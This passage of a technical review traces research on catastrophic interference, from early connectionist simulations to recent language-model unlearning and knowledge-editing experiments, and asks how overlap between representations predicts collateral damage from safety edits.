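A linear network with four inputs shows how the rule works. Suppose it has learned only the pattern A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and now receives B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). It reproduces the part of B that lies along A, which is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The remainder, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75), is the novelty vector. Its dot product with A is zero, so a weight change based on it does not affect the network's output for A. Its dot product with B is 0.75, so the change still reduces the error on B.

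This slows learning, because the weights no longer move in the direction that reduces the error fastest. But Kortge pointed out that half of all possible directions reduce the error to some degree, so it is possible to choose one that interferes less with what the network has already learned. AlphaEdit likewise chooses update directions that avoid retained keys.

Kortge trained networks with 32 input units, 16 hidden units and 32 output units on 15 patterns, one after another. The novelty rule reduced forgetting for random patterns. It also kept interference very low when all the patterns were variations on one prototype, where ordinary backpropagation caused heavy forgetting. In preliminary runs, however, the rule stored information less well than backpropagation when the network was small for its task and trained for a long time on each pattern.

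The rule is poorly suited to edits that contradict existing knowledge. Such contradictions could not arise in Kortge's networks, because the correct output was always the input itself. But if a network that links names to facts were taught a new birthplace for Elon Musk, the input would be completely familiar. With so little novelty for the rule to use, the network would either learn the change very slowly or have to use directions that other facts also use.

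### What separation costs

In the summary of the 1993 workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, French reported that sharpening was ineffective for large data sets because localised codes leave the hidden layer with fewer possible patterns. Murre noted the related problem that sharpened networks often fail to learn a list at all because its patterns collide.

A larger layer eases this shortage. With two active units per pattern, 8 units allow 28 different patterns and 1,000 units allow 499,500. But the most patterns that can exist without sharing any units grows only from 4 to 500, so a large network can represent every item with a distinct code much more easily than with a separate set of weights.

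French's next technique, prototype biasing, was meant to keep hidden patterns well separated without making them sparse. A second network learned a prototype for each desired output, and training pulled the hidden pattern for a new item towards its prototype and away from the pattern for the previous item. The strength of the push away depended on how much the two desired outputs differed. Forgetting fell significantly. If an edit gave a familiar input a very different answer, this rule would push its hidden pattern strongly, but only away from the pattern for the item immediately before it.

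The other limit concerned generalisation, which French had expected sharpening to weaken, though he had not measured the effect. In Lewandowsky's simulations, sharpening was one of the methods that left generalisation intact. Lewandowsky argued that this was because sharpening makes the final weights more robust without changing how the hidden units respond to their inputs.

Generalisation did suffer when the researcher fixed in advance which inputs each hidden unit responds to and eliminated the overlap between units. ALCOVE, John Kruschke's model of category learning, also has fixed hidden units, each of which responds strongly only to inputs close to its own position in the input space. Widening the range of inputs that each unit responds to increases interference, but narrowing it reduces how much the network generalises from one input to another.

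The workshop summary gives no figures for the size of either effect. The simulations suggest that a safety edit can be local without generalizing less well. But if the edit is local because it relies on units that respond to a very narrow range of inputs, it will probably work for the trained wording and fail for others.

Lewandowsky also reduced interference by recoding the inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have a dot product of 1. After recoding, they become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which have a dot product of 0. This works when a researcher chooses the input patterns by hand, but nobody chooses the patterns in the inner layers of a language model that way.

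### Pretraining and the size of the error

The gradient rule for a linear associator supports French's remark that high overlap does the most harm when the output error is also large. Prior knowledge could reduce either the overlap or the error.

Hetherington and Ken McRae reported in 1993 that pretraining nearly eliminated interference. The pretraining lowered the overlap between new items. It may also have reduced the error on those items, because a random sample from a very regular domain is enough to teach a network the regularities. The network then gets most new items right before it trains on them, which leaves little error to correct.

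The difference matters for an edit that contradicts what the model knows. Pretraining may still have left the target's pattern well separated from others, but the edit can't benefit from a small error, because the model's knowledge favors a different answer from the one the edit is meant to teach.

### A trout, a cardinal and a penguin

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly demonstrated interference by teaching a network about a penguin, to support their theory that the brain needs both a fast and a slow memory system (*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, 1995). McClelland later tested how much this interference depended on the penguin being an unusual bird (*Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, 2013).

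The network was trained on facts about two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Each had its own input unit, and four more input units specified a relation: "is a", "is", "can" or "has". When the units for "canary" and "can" were on, the network had to activate the outputs "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The item units fed eight representation units. These and the relation units fed 15 hidden units, which fed 36 output units. The network had about 800 connections.

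After training the network on the original facts for 1,000 rounds, McClelland used a spare input unit for a new animal and trained the network on two facts about it, without repeating any of the old ones. The new animal was a trout (a fish that swims), a cardinal (a bird that flies) or a penguin (a bird that swims). The network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly, with little effect on the animals it already knew. It learned the penguin more slowly, and its errors on the known birds and fish rose considerably.

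The connections from an animal's input unit to the representation units serve only that animal, so changing them can't disturb another. All items share the later connections. Learning both facts about the trout involves the same change to its own input connections, which gives it the pattern the network already uses for fish. These changes add up, so the error soon shrinks and the shared connections hardly need to change.

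Learning that the penguin "is a bird" pulls its private connections towards the pattern for birds, and learning that it "can swim" pulls them towards the pattern for fish. The two partly cancel, leaving the penguin with a pattern in between that partially activates "bird", "fish", "fly" and "swim". Training then has to correct these outputs through the shared connections. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) explains that this tends to make the network classify all the animals as birds, which is wrong for the fish, and answer that they all swim and don't fly, which is wrong for the known birds.

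McClelland checked this explanation by freezing every connection except those used only by the new animal. After 20 rounds, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than to the wrong one, and the results for the cardinal were similar. The penguin did not reach that standard even after 100 rounds. The network could not learn the penguin properly without changing connections that other items depended on.

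In a second simulation, McClelland measured how much the changes to the connections cancelled out, comparing the trout and the cardinal with three nonsense items that mixed the properties of plants and animals. He divided the net change in the connections into the representation units by the sum of all the individual changes, so a ratio of 1 would mean that no change undid another. The ratio was 0.93 in the runs with the trout or cardinal and 0.27 in the runs with the nonsense items.

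The errors on the most informative outputs started at nearly the same level, 0.81 for the trout and cardinal and 0.86 for the nonsense items. After five rounds, the error had fallen to 0.47 for the trout and cardinal but only to about 0.83 for the nonsense items. This qualifies French's point about large output errors. A large error does little harm if the network can remove it through connections that other items don't use, but more if it persists and keeps changing connections that the items share.

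The trout and cardinal were very easy cases, however. McClelland and colleagues note that they had no distinguishing features and that their properties matched those of the salmon and the robin. The network was in effect learning a new name for something it already knew. Most real facts add something new. In the same paper, McClelland and colleagues argue that a network can quickly learn the part of a new item that fits existing distinctions, but that a new distinction requires gradual training mixed with old items. They describe interference as a matter of degree, and expect items that are completely at odds with the learned structure to damage everything the network knows.

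Some safety edits resemble the penguin example because they require a model to combine the content of one family of requests with the response it gives to another. For example, a model may need to refuse questions about making viruses more transmissible but answer other biology questions. The simulation suggests that the model will refuse ordinary biology questions more often unless it can separate the target requests through weights or directions that few other requests use. This is an extrapolation, because McClelland added a new animal rather than altering an old one.

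### Why small networks cannot settle the matter

Each animal in the penguin network had its own input unit, and therefore connections that no other animal used. A language model receives names and topics as sequences of tokens that also occur elsewhere, so fewer connections are used only by the target of an edit. The simulation may therefore understate the damage from an edit. But a language model also has thousands of dimensions in each layer, so it may be able to separate the target along a direction that few other facts use.

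The simulation also doesn't show which edits would contradict what a language model has learned. McClelland knew all 32 examples in the small network's training set, and none included a bird that swam. A language model's training data covers penguins, ducks and many other exceptions, so a swimming bird is consistent with what it has learned. For a less familiar target, a developer can't easily tell in advance whether the model already has a suitable pattern to reuse.

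The early results on network size also seem to conflict. Murre increased the hidden layer from 5 units to 20 and found slightly more interference, if anything. The explanation was that about half the units are active for any item, so items share more active units in a larger layer. Kortge found that larger networks forgot considerably less when the patterns were random. When the patterns were variations on a prototype, however, a network four times as wide in every layer forgot at least as much as the smaller one under ordinary backpropagation.

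The choice of patterns can probably explain the disagreement. Kortge's random patterns had entries of −0.5 and 0.5, so the average cosine between them was zero. Murre's random patterns had entries between 0 and 1, which gives an average cosine of about 0.75. They were more alike than even Kortge's variations on a prototype, which averaged 0.25. If this explanation is right, a larger network protects items unrelated to the new one but does little for items that resemble it. A language model's size would then give the least protection to the retained material most similar to a safety edit's target.

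Methods that work at one network size may also fail at another. Before sharpening, French and a colleague tried giving different connections different learning rates. French wrote that this gave promising results on very small networks but did not scale to larger ones.

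## Experiments that change how separately a language model stores its knowledge

Researchers who work on unlearning have long suspected that collateral damage is worse when the knowledge being removed is entangled with the model's other knowledge. They had tested this by changing the forget set or the unlearning method, but either change can alter the damage for other reasons. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the model and kept the data and methods the same.

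### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

The experiment used six language models, each with 254 million weights, trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group that was not used for training during unlearning. Everything else was the retain set.

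To separate biology from the rest, they used a training procedure called selective gradient masking. In each of the 16 layers they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units as a biology subnetwork. The procedure treats training text in one of three ways:

1. For biology articles, the network runs normally, but the training program discards all weight changes outside the biology subnetwork.
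2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switches the biology subnetwork off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. For the remaining articles, training is ordinary and can change any weight.

French's activation sharpening kept individual items apart, whereas this procedure keeps one whole body of knowledge apart from everything else.

The six models received ordinary training and then masked training, which made up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their steps. Scattering the masked steps through the whole run would have separated the biology knowledge even in the lightly masked models, because of absorption. This is the tendency of unlabelled biology text to also change the biology subnetwork more than the rest of the model, once that subnetwork has begun to specialise.

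To check that the models really differed, the researchers sampled passages from two subject areas at a time and averaged the last layer's activations over each passage. Each passage then became a point in space, and each subject area a cloud of points. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
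- Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points so that differences in the shape of the clouds count as well as differences in position, then measures the squared distance between the two averages.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

On all three measures, biology became more separate from the other subjects as the share of masked training rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models split into three that were more entangled and three that were more separated. The retained and adjacent topics also separated from each other, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology separated from the retained topics.

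### Damage at equal forgetting

The researchers then used three unlearning methods to try to remove biology knowledge from every model, without deleting the biology subnetwork or giving the methods any information about it.

Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while lowering it on the retain set. It multiplies the loss on each biology token by the token's probability to the power 0.1. A token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.63, and one with a probability of one in a million gets 0.25. This slows the runaway growth in loss that plain gradient ascent can cause.

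Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their starting values. It uses no biology text, so the model loses its knowledge of biology only because nothing in the training preserves it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes one layer's activations for biology text towards random targets and keeps its activations for retained text near their original values. It changes MLP weights in that layer and the two before it.

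The researchers compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology, because a method can look harmless if it has removed little. At that point, the geometric mean of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token is about two-thirds of what it was before. The table compares the three most separated models with the one that had no masked training.

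| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Slightly lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest support for the prediction that damage grows with overlap. Its results fall into the same two groups as the entanglement measures, and separation also protected the adjacent topics, which no method was designed to preserve. The result for weight divergence regularisation is only suggestive.

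RMU's results tracked entanglement less closely. The model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated group, although its measured entanglement was much higher. In every model, RMU also did roughly a hundred times less damage to retained topics than weight divergence regularisation did. The choice of method therefore mattered more here than the model's entanglement, and a fourfold reduction in such a small loss may not matter in practice.

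Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also change other properties of a model. For example, masking concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, so the models also differ in where that knowledge is stored, which seems likely to matter.

The heavily masked models probably also knew less biology to begin with. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), who developed selective gradient masking, found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a fully masked model learned biology only as well as an ordinary model given 85% less compute. Wybitul and colleagues measured every loss relative to the model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may be easier to produce cleanly in a model that has less biology to remove.

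The experiment also can't show whether damage is proportional to overlap, as French proposed in 1991, because many curves would fit results from only two clusters of models.

### Separation as a way to remove knowledge

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking to remove knowledge directly. After training, they set the reserved subnetwork's weights to zero.

Selective gradient masking is a form of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024 to control which parts of a network each training example can change. Their original version blocked gradients at the activations of units. This altered the learning signal for the remaining weights and still let text about the target change some weights outside the subnetwork reserved for it. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the unwanted weight changes.

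Shilov and colleagues compared the method with leaving text out of the training data. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted the losses into compute to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training on all the data would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

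| Method | Penalty on general topics | Penalty on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |

The penalty on biology itself was 99% with masking and about 95% with either filter. The negative figures arise because the freed compute was used to train the filtered models on more text about general topics.

Performance fell most on the retained material closest to the target, which is consistent with the forecast. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since medicine depends on biology and even the weak filter reduced performance on the adjacent topics. But masking reduced it over five times as much as the weak filter did. A developer who judged masking only by its 5% penalty on general topics would miss most of the damage.

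Separation also made biology harder to learn. Under full masking, the model can use the shared weights to process biology articles but cannot update those weights from them, which probably explains the 85% penalty before deletion. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the subnetwork and let training on biology articles update the embeddings and some of the MLP weights, that penalty fell to 30%. Deletion then removed less, and the penalty on biology after deletion was 88% instead of 99%. Knowledge that shares more weights is easier to learn and harder to remove, which is a version of the trade-off French expected.

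A developer who already has a trained model can't use masking from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers copied the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and weakened the originals. They then trained the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, while training the router to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remained elsewhere.

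In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the added experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on MMLU by less than 3 points. Separation can therefore work in a model more than a hundred times larger than those of Shilov and colleagues. But MMLU covers many subjects, so a small change in it is weak evidence that the model kept its harmless knowledge of virology.

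In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) separated knowledge much more finely. They trained a billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source that someone might want to remove. Every MLP had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article used a fixed random set of 100. Two articles have only 1.25 of these units in common on average, so the design resembles the sparse codes of the older memory models. The model tends to store facts that appear in one article in that article's assigned units, where few other articles interfere with them, and facts that recur across articles in the shared units.

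To remove an article, the researchers switched from its set of units to that of the most similar article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article but kept those that other articles also contained. Two gradient-based unlearning methods damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target. When the researchers made the pool of units smaller, the articles' sets overlapped more, the model learned less, and slightly more article-specific knowledge ended up in the shared units.

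This separation did not measurably reduce general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, against 55.5% for a standard model of the same size. But on Winogrande, both models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing, so a modest loss may have gone undetected.

The model could still work out some of the removed article's facts from other articles, as could a model retrained without the article. This is the right outcome for a copyright request, but a safety edit may need to remove dangerous knowledge even when the model can infer it from harmless sources.

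### Sparse updates

An edit can also be sparse in a model that isn't divided by subject. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced the MLP in one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. The model reads 128 of these slots for each token. To teach it something new, they updated only the slots it used heavily on the new text and rarely on ordinary training text.

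The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and measured how much its score fell on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. They compared their method with full finetuning, which can change every weight, and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix.

| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
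|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. Each step updated 500 slots, or about half a million weights.

The three methods started from different models, and the one with a memory layer already contained more knowledge. The main comparison also used a different optimiser for the sparse method. When all three methods used the same optimiser, the sparse method still caused less forgetting.

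Comparing different ways to choose the slots gives a better test of overlap. When Lin and colleagues chose slots only by how heavily the new text used them, ignoring how often other text did, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The number of slots was the same, so this supports the view that overlap matters separately from the size of the edit.

The follow-up *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports that sparse updates caused little forgetting, while full finetuning badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The paper's new rule for choosing which memory slots to update improved retention when the training signal was weak, but the balance between retaining old knowledge and learning new facts varied with the task.

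Lin and colleagues' results are some evidence against French's expectation that sparseness weakens generalisation. Their model learned new facts from statements and then answered questions about them, so the facts carried over to at least one other form of wording.

However, the training method may explain much of this success. Each batch contained many paraphrases of one fact, and the slots that most of the paraphrases used ranked highest. All the paraphrases of a fact and the later question typically shared 100 to 500 slots, and in three worked examples, updating only 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. Training on a single wording would probably pick out more slots specific to that wording.

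The question test also did not cover a fact's consequences, such as when a swimmer with a four-year ban could compete again. The trivia experiment only added facts, and a few hundred slots may not be enough for a safety edit that has to override an answer many parts of the model already support.

### Where knowledge sits

Where a model stores the target knowledge (localisation) does not determine how much that knowledge overlaps with other knowledge (entanglement). A model could store biology in a small group of units that it also uses for chemistry, or spread it over a whole layer along directions that few other subjects use.

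Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores knowledge helps to remove it. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They first trained all of each model's weights on 90% of the questions. Then they taught it the other 10% by changing only the outgoing weights of a random tenth of the MLP units, so they knew exactly where the new training had taken place. Finally, they tried to make the model forget that 10% by changing either those same weights or the weights of an equal number of randomly chosen units elsewhere.

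Editing the true location gave no reliable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, none of the 16 differences came close to statistical significance. Changes in the wrong place could also make the MLP outputs resemble those of a model that had never learned the material. Each layer adds up the contributions of many units, so new contributions from some units can cancel old ones from others.

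Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of localisation in *LACUNA*. They stored the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They split the people into six groups, three in the forget set and three in the retain set, and let each group's details change a different random 5% of the eligible weights.

They then checked whether existing unlearning methods mainly changed the weights that held the target, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. Another method, AlphaEdit, could not separate targets from similar details the model was meant to keep. When the researchers made it more aggressive, the model's recall of both declined almost equally.

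Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle" that used a simple gradient method but could change only the weights in which they had planted the targets. It forgot roughly as much of the target information as the best existing method and retained more of the rest. After the researchers trained the models on other people's details, the oracle leaked the fewest email addresses. But the best existing method did equally well on this test for numerical details, and in one case a less precise method leaked nothing.

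The two studies may disagree because of their designs. In Lee and colleagues' models, the earlier training had changed every weight, so the target's location also held retained facts, and there was no obvious reason for an edit there to do less damage than one elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues put the retained people's details in different weights from the target's, so the oracle could avoid them. If this explanation is right, knowing the target's location helps limit damage mainly when the retained material is stored elsewhere. Reduced entanglement would then also be a more likely explanation for Wybitul and colleagues' results than concentration in a few weights alone.

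The oracle used a different training objective from the methods it outperformed, which could also explain its advantage. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by applying the same objective in both locations.

Location may also matter because different layers have different functions. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the MLP layers that add facts about a subject to its representation from the later components that turn those facts into an answer. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to change which sports the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. Each edit could change only the fact-lookup layers, only components that strongly affect the output, or the whole model.

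On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, only the edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over well, beating the alternatives by more than 40%. On CounterFact, edits to those layers also carried over better to paraphrases and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. This fits Lewandowsky's finding that separation need not reduce generalisation.

When researchers edited the fact-lookup layers, retraining the model on half of the edited athletes recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy on the other half, compared with up to 63% when they edited the output components. The advantage of editing the fact-lookup layers was much smaller when the researchers changed every athlete in a sport at once. Edits to most locations then performed about equally, although the fact-lookup edits still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. A safety edit that targets a whole category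 of requests may be more like changing every athlete in a sport than changing 16 separate facts.

### Size and length of pretraining

Developers can't choose where a model stores most of its knowledge, but larger models or longer pretraining might separate it anyway. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer, 2022) found that pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch when they learned new tasks in sequence, and that forgetting declined further with larger models and more pretraining data. The patterns for different classes also became closer to perpendicular with scale. This agrees with the 1993 finding that pretraining reduces overlap and interference.

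Selective gradient masking also became more effective as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories, labelled only some of the Spanish text, and confined what the models learned from the labelled Spanish to a subnetwork. They then deleted the subnetwork and estimated how much Spanish the remaining weights had learned.

In one run with the largest model, the remaining weights had learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leak of about 0.7%. Smaller models consistently leaked more. But even the largest model was tiny by current standards. The experiment also measured how well training kept two languages apart, which may not predict the damage from a later edit.

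Other studies of language models suggest the opposite. Yun Luo and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, larger ones forgot more during successive rounds of finetuning. They suggested that this may be simply because the larger models had more to forget.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues cast doubt on the benefit of longer pretraining. After the same instruction training, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attributed this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continued.

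These results don't necessarily contradict those of 2022. Broad pretraining can reduce overlap at first, while very long pretraining of a small model can leave its weights so finely adjusted that even a small change does damage. If the same holds for targeted edits, an edit of a given size could do more collateral damage to a long-trained model than to an earlier version of it.

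## Studies that test whether similarity forecasts the damage

Wybitul and colleagues changed how entangled their models were before they tried to remove anything. A developer with a finished model usually can't do that, but can measure how close the target set is to various retained items and test the closest ones most carefully. This helps only if closeness measured before an edit forecasts the damage after it. The evidence that it does is fairly good for unlearning and fact editing, but poor for ordinary finetuning.

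### How damage falls with distance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage spreads from one subject to others. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately, in two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and with three methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the target text.
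- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same, but pushes less hard once the target text has become unlikely.
- UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own earlier outputs with the scores of the target words turned down.

Their main measure of damage was perplexity, which doubles when the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token halves. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages for one combination, Llama with gradient ascent:

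| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Fall in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.20 times | 9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same subject | 3.80 times | 3.6 points |
| Passages on other subjects | 2.42 times | 2.9 points |

Average perplexity rose in the same order in all six combinations of model and method. This supports the forecast that damage grows with overlap. On the questions, however, the model lost nearly as much accuracy on other subjects as on the rest of the target's own subject.

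Gradient ascent is an extreme case, because nothing in its training protected other material. NPO and UNDIAL did much less damage, but they also removed much less, raising perplexity on the forget set by only 5 to 65%. These results therefore don't show which method is more precise.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) proves a general result that explains why edits damage close neighbours. If an edit is small and the model responds smoothly to it, shifting the representation of one input must also shift the representation of every input within a certain distance. The proof does not guarantee that the representations of more distant inputs stay unchanged.

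Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found a similar decline in unlearning tests on facts about well-known entities. They measured distance between the model's representations, and the retained items closest to the forget set lost the most. These distances changed by only 1.1% on average during unlearning, and the rankings at different training steps were nearly identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.998 (1 means identical rankings). At least in this test, a developer could have ranked the retained items once, before unlearning began, and used that ranking throughout.

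### Retraining as the reference

All of these language-model studies compared the edited model with the original. That comparison counts every loss as damage, including losses that would also occur in a model never trained on the target data. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) instead compared the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the target data, and counted as collateral damage only the harm that retraining would have avoided.

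The researchers worked with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. In the main experiment, they removed half of the couch photos from a 100-class training set and retrained the model. It recognised 47.4% of the removed couches and 49.6% of couches in the test set. The two figures are similar because the model had not trained on either group of photos. A model that had perfectly unlearned the removed couches would therefore still recognise about half of them, so pushing that figure to zero would be a mistake.

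| Method | Accuracy on all retained photos | Accuracy on retained couches | Accuracy on test couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |

Influence unlearning uses a formula to estimate how the weights would have differed without the removed data. Its average performance on the retained photos almost perfectly matched that of retraining. But the model no longer recognized a quarter of the retained couch photos, which were too few to affect the average much. Dolgova and Stich grouped all photos by their similarity to the removed ones and found that the unlearned model differed most from the retrained model on the most similar groups, for both retained and test photos.

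The choice of reference model probably matters little for Su and colleagues' results. Removing 50 passages from a pretraining corpus would hardly change what a model knows about the rest of the subject, so nearly all the damage they measured is likely to be collateral. The choice matters more for a safety edit that removes a whole field. Shilov and colleagues found that leaving biology articles out of training also made a model somewhat worse at medicine and chemistry. Anyone who compared the edited model with the original would attribute that loss to the unlearning method too.

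### Ranking retained items by predicted harm

Dolgova and Stich also derived that, in linear regression with one removed item, gradient ascent raises the expected squared error on a retained item, relative to retraining, roughly in proportion to the squared dot product of the two items' representations. This is the overlap rule for a linear associator, with the dot product squared because the error is squared.

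With several removed items, the relevant quantity is how much of the retained item lies in the forgotten subspace, which contains every weighted sum of the removed items' representations. Dolgova and Stich analysed random labelling, a method that trains the model on random answers for the removed items. They assumed a linear classifier with enough dimensions to fit all its training data exactly. If training includes no weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), the score of a retained item differs from its score under retraining by

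α₁ × (change in score of removed item 1) + α₂ × (change in score of removed item 2) + …

The α values are the weights that rebuild the part of the retained item inside the subspace.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose an edit removes two items with perpendicular representations of length 1. The first two coordinates of each retained item give its overlap with the removed items, and the third lies outside the subspace:

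- A = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)
- B = (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- C = (0.5, −0.5, 0.71)
- D = (0.1, 0.2, 0.97)

| Item | Cosine with the nearest removed item | Cosine with the removed items' average | Share inside the subspace | Change in score if both removed items fall by 2 | Change in score if the first falls by 2 and the second rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −2.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
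| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −2.0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Ranking by the nearest removed item puts B most at risk, while ranking by the share inside the subspace gives the order A, B, C, D. If both removed items fall, the actual order of harm is A, B, D, C, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the subspace ranking. If one rises and the other falls, their effects cancel for A and add up for C, and the correlation drops to 0.2.

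The share inside the subspace therefore shows how exposed an item is, but the harm also depends on the direction of the edit. Similarity to the average target ranks items by harm in exactly the right order when all the targets move the same way. A safety edit that teaches the same refusal for every target is probably closer to that case than a batch of unrelated factual corrections.

Whether an answer becomes wrong also depends on its starting score. Suppose an answer is right only if its score is positive. If A starts at 3 and D starts at 0.5, the first edit leaves A right but makes D wrong.

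Dolgova and Stich's analysis also covers training on all the retained data during unlearning. In their linear setting, the model's predictions on every retained training item eventually match those of a retrained model. Predictions on new items that lie partly in the forgotten subspace can still differ, so testing only on the retained data would miss damage that would show up on new items.

### Forecasts from the text alone

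Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. They described each pair of a forget set and a test set with 80 features, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and distance in meaning. They computed the measures of meaning with a small embedding model, separate from the two models they unlearned.

They predicted the logarithm of the rise in perplexity on the test set, divided by the same logarithm for the forget set. A value of 0 means no damage to the test set, and 1 means it was damaged as much as the forget set. The averages for Llama with gradient ascent correspond to about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

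They first trained predictors on eight subjects and tested them on a ninth, rotating through all nine. For five of the six combinations of model and method, the best of three types of predictor explained 82 to 87% of the variation. For the sixth, NPO on Qwen, it explained 53%. On a tenth subject that they had kept out entirely, the best predictor explained 58 to 89%. These figures slightly overstate how well the approach would work in practice, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which type would do best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one type explained 75% of the variation on the tenth subject and another only 26%.

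Features that compared the forget set with the test set gave the best forecasts. The strongest was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, or centroids. Su and colleagues then ran a control on Llama that used only centroid features. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual damage.

| Unlearning method | Centroid features only | All 80 features |
|---|---|---|
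| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Distance in meaning accounted for much of the predictive power, but not all of it. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than the absolute correlations, which are uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports at least 0.86 for UNDIAL under the same kind of test.

These results support French's forecast only indirectly, because it concerned overlap inside the network that forgets, whereas Su and colleagues used a different network to measure how similar the topics were. Similar topics probably do overlap more inside the network that forgets, but Hu and colleagues also measured overlaps that came from coincidences of spelling, which an embedding of meaning could miss.

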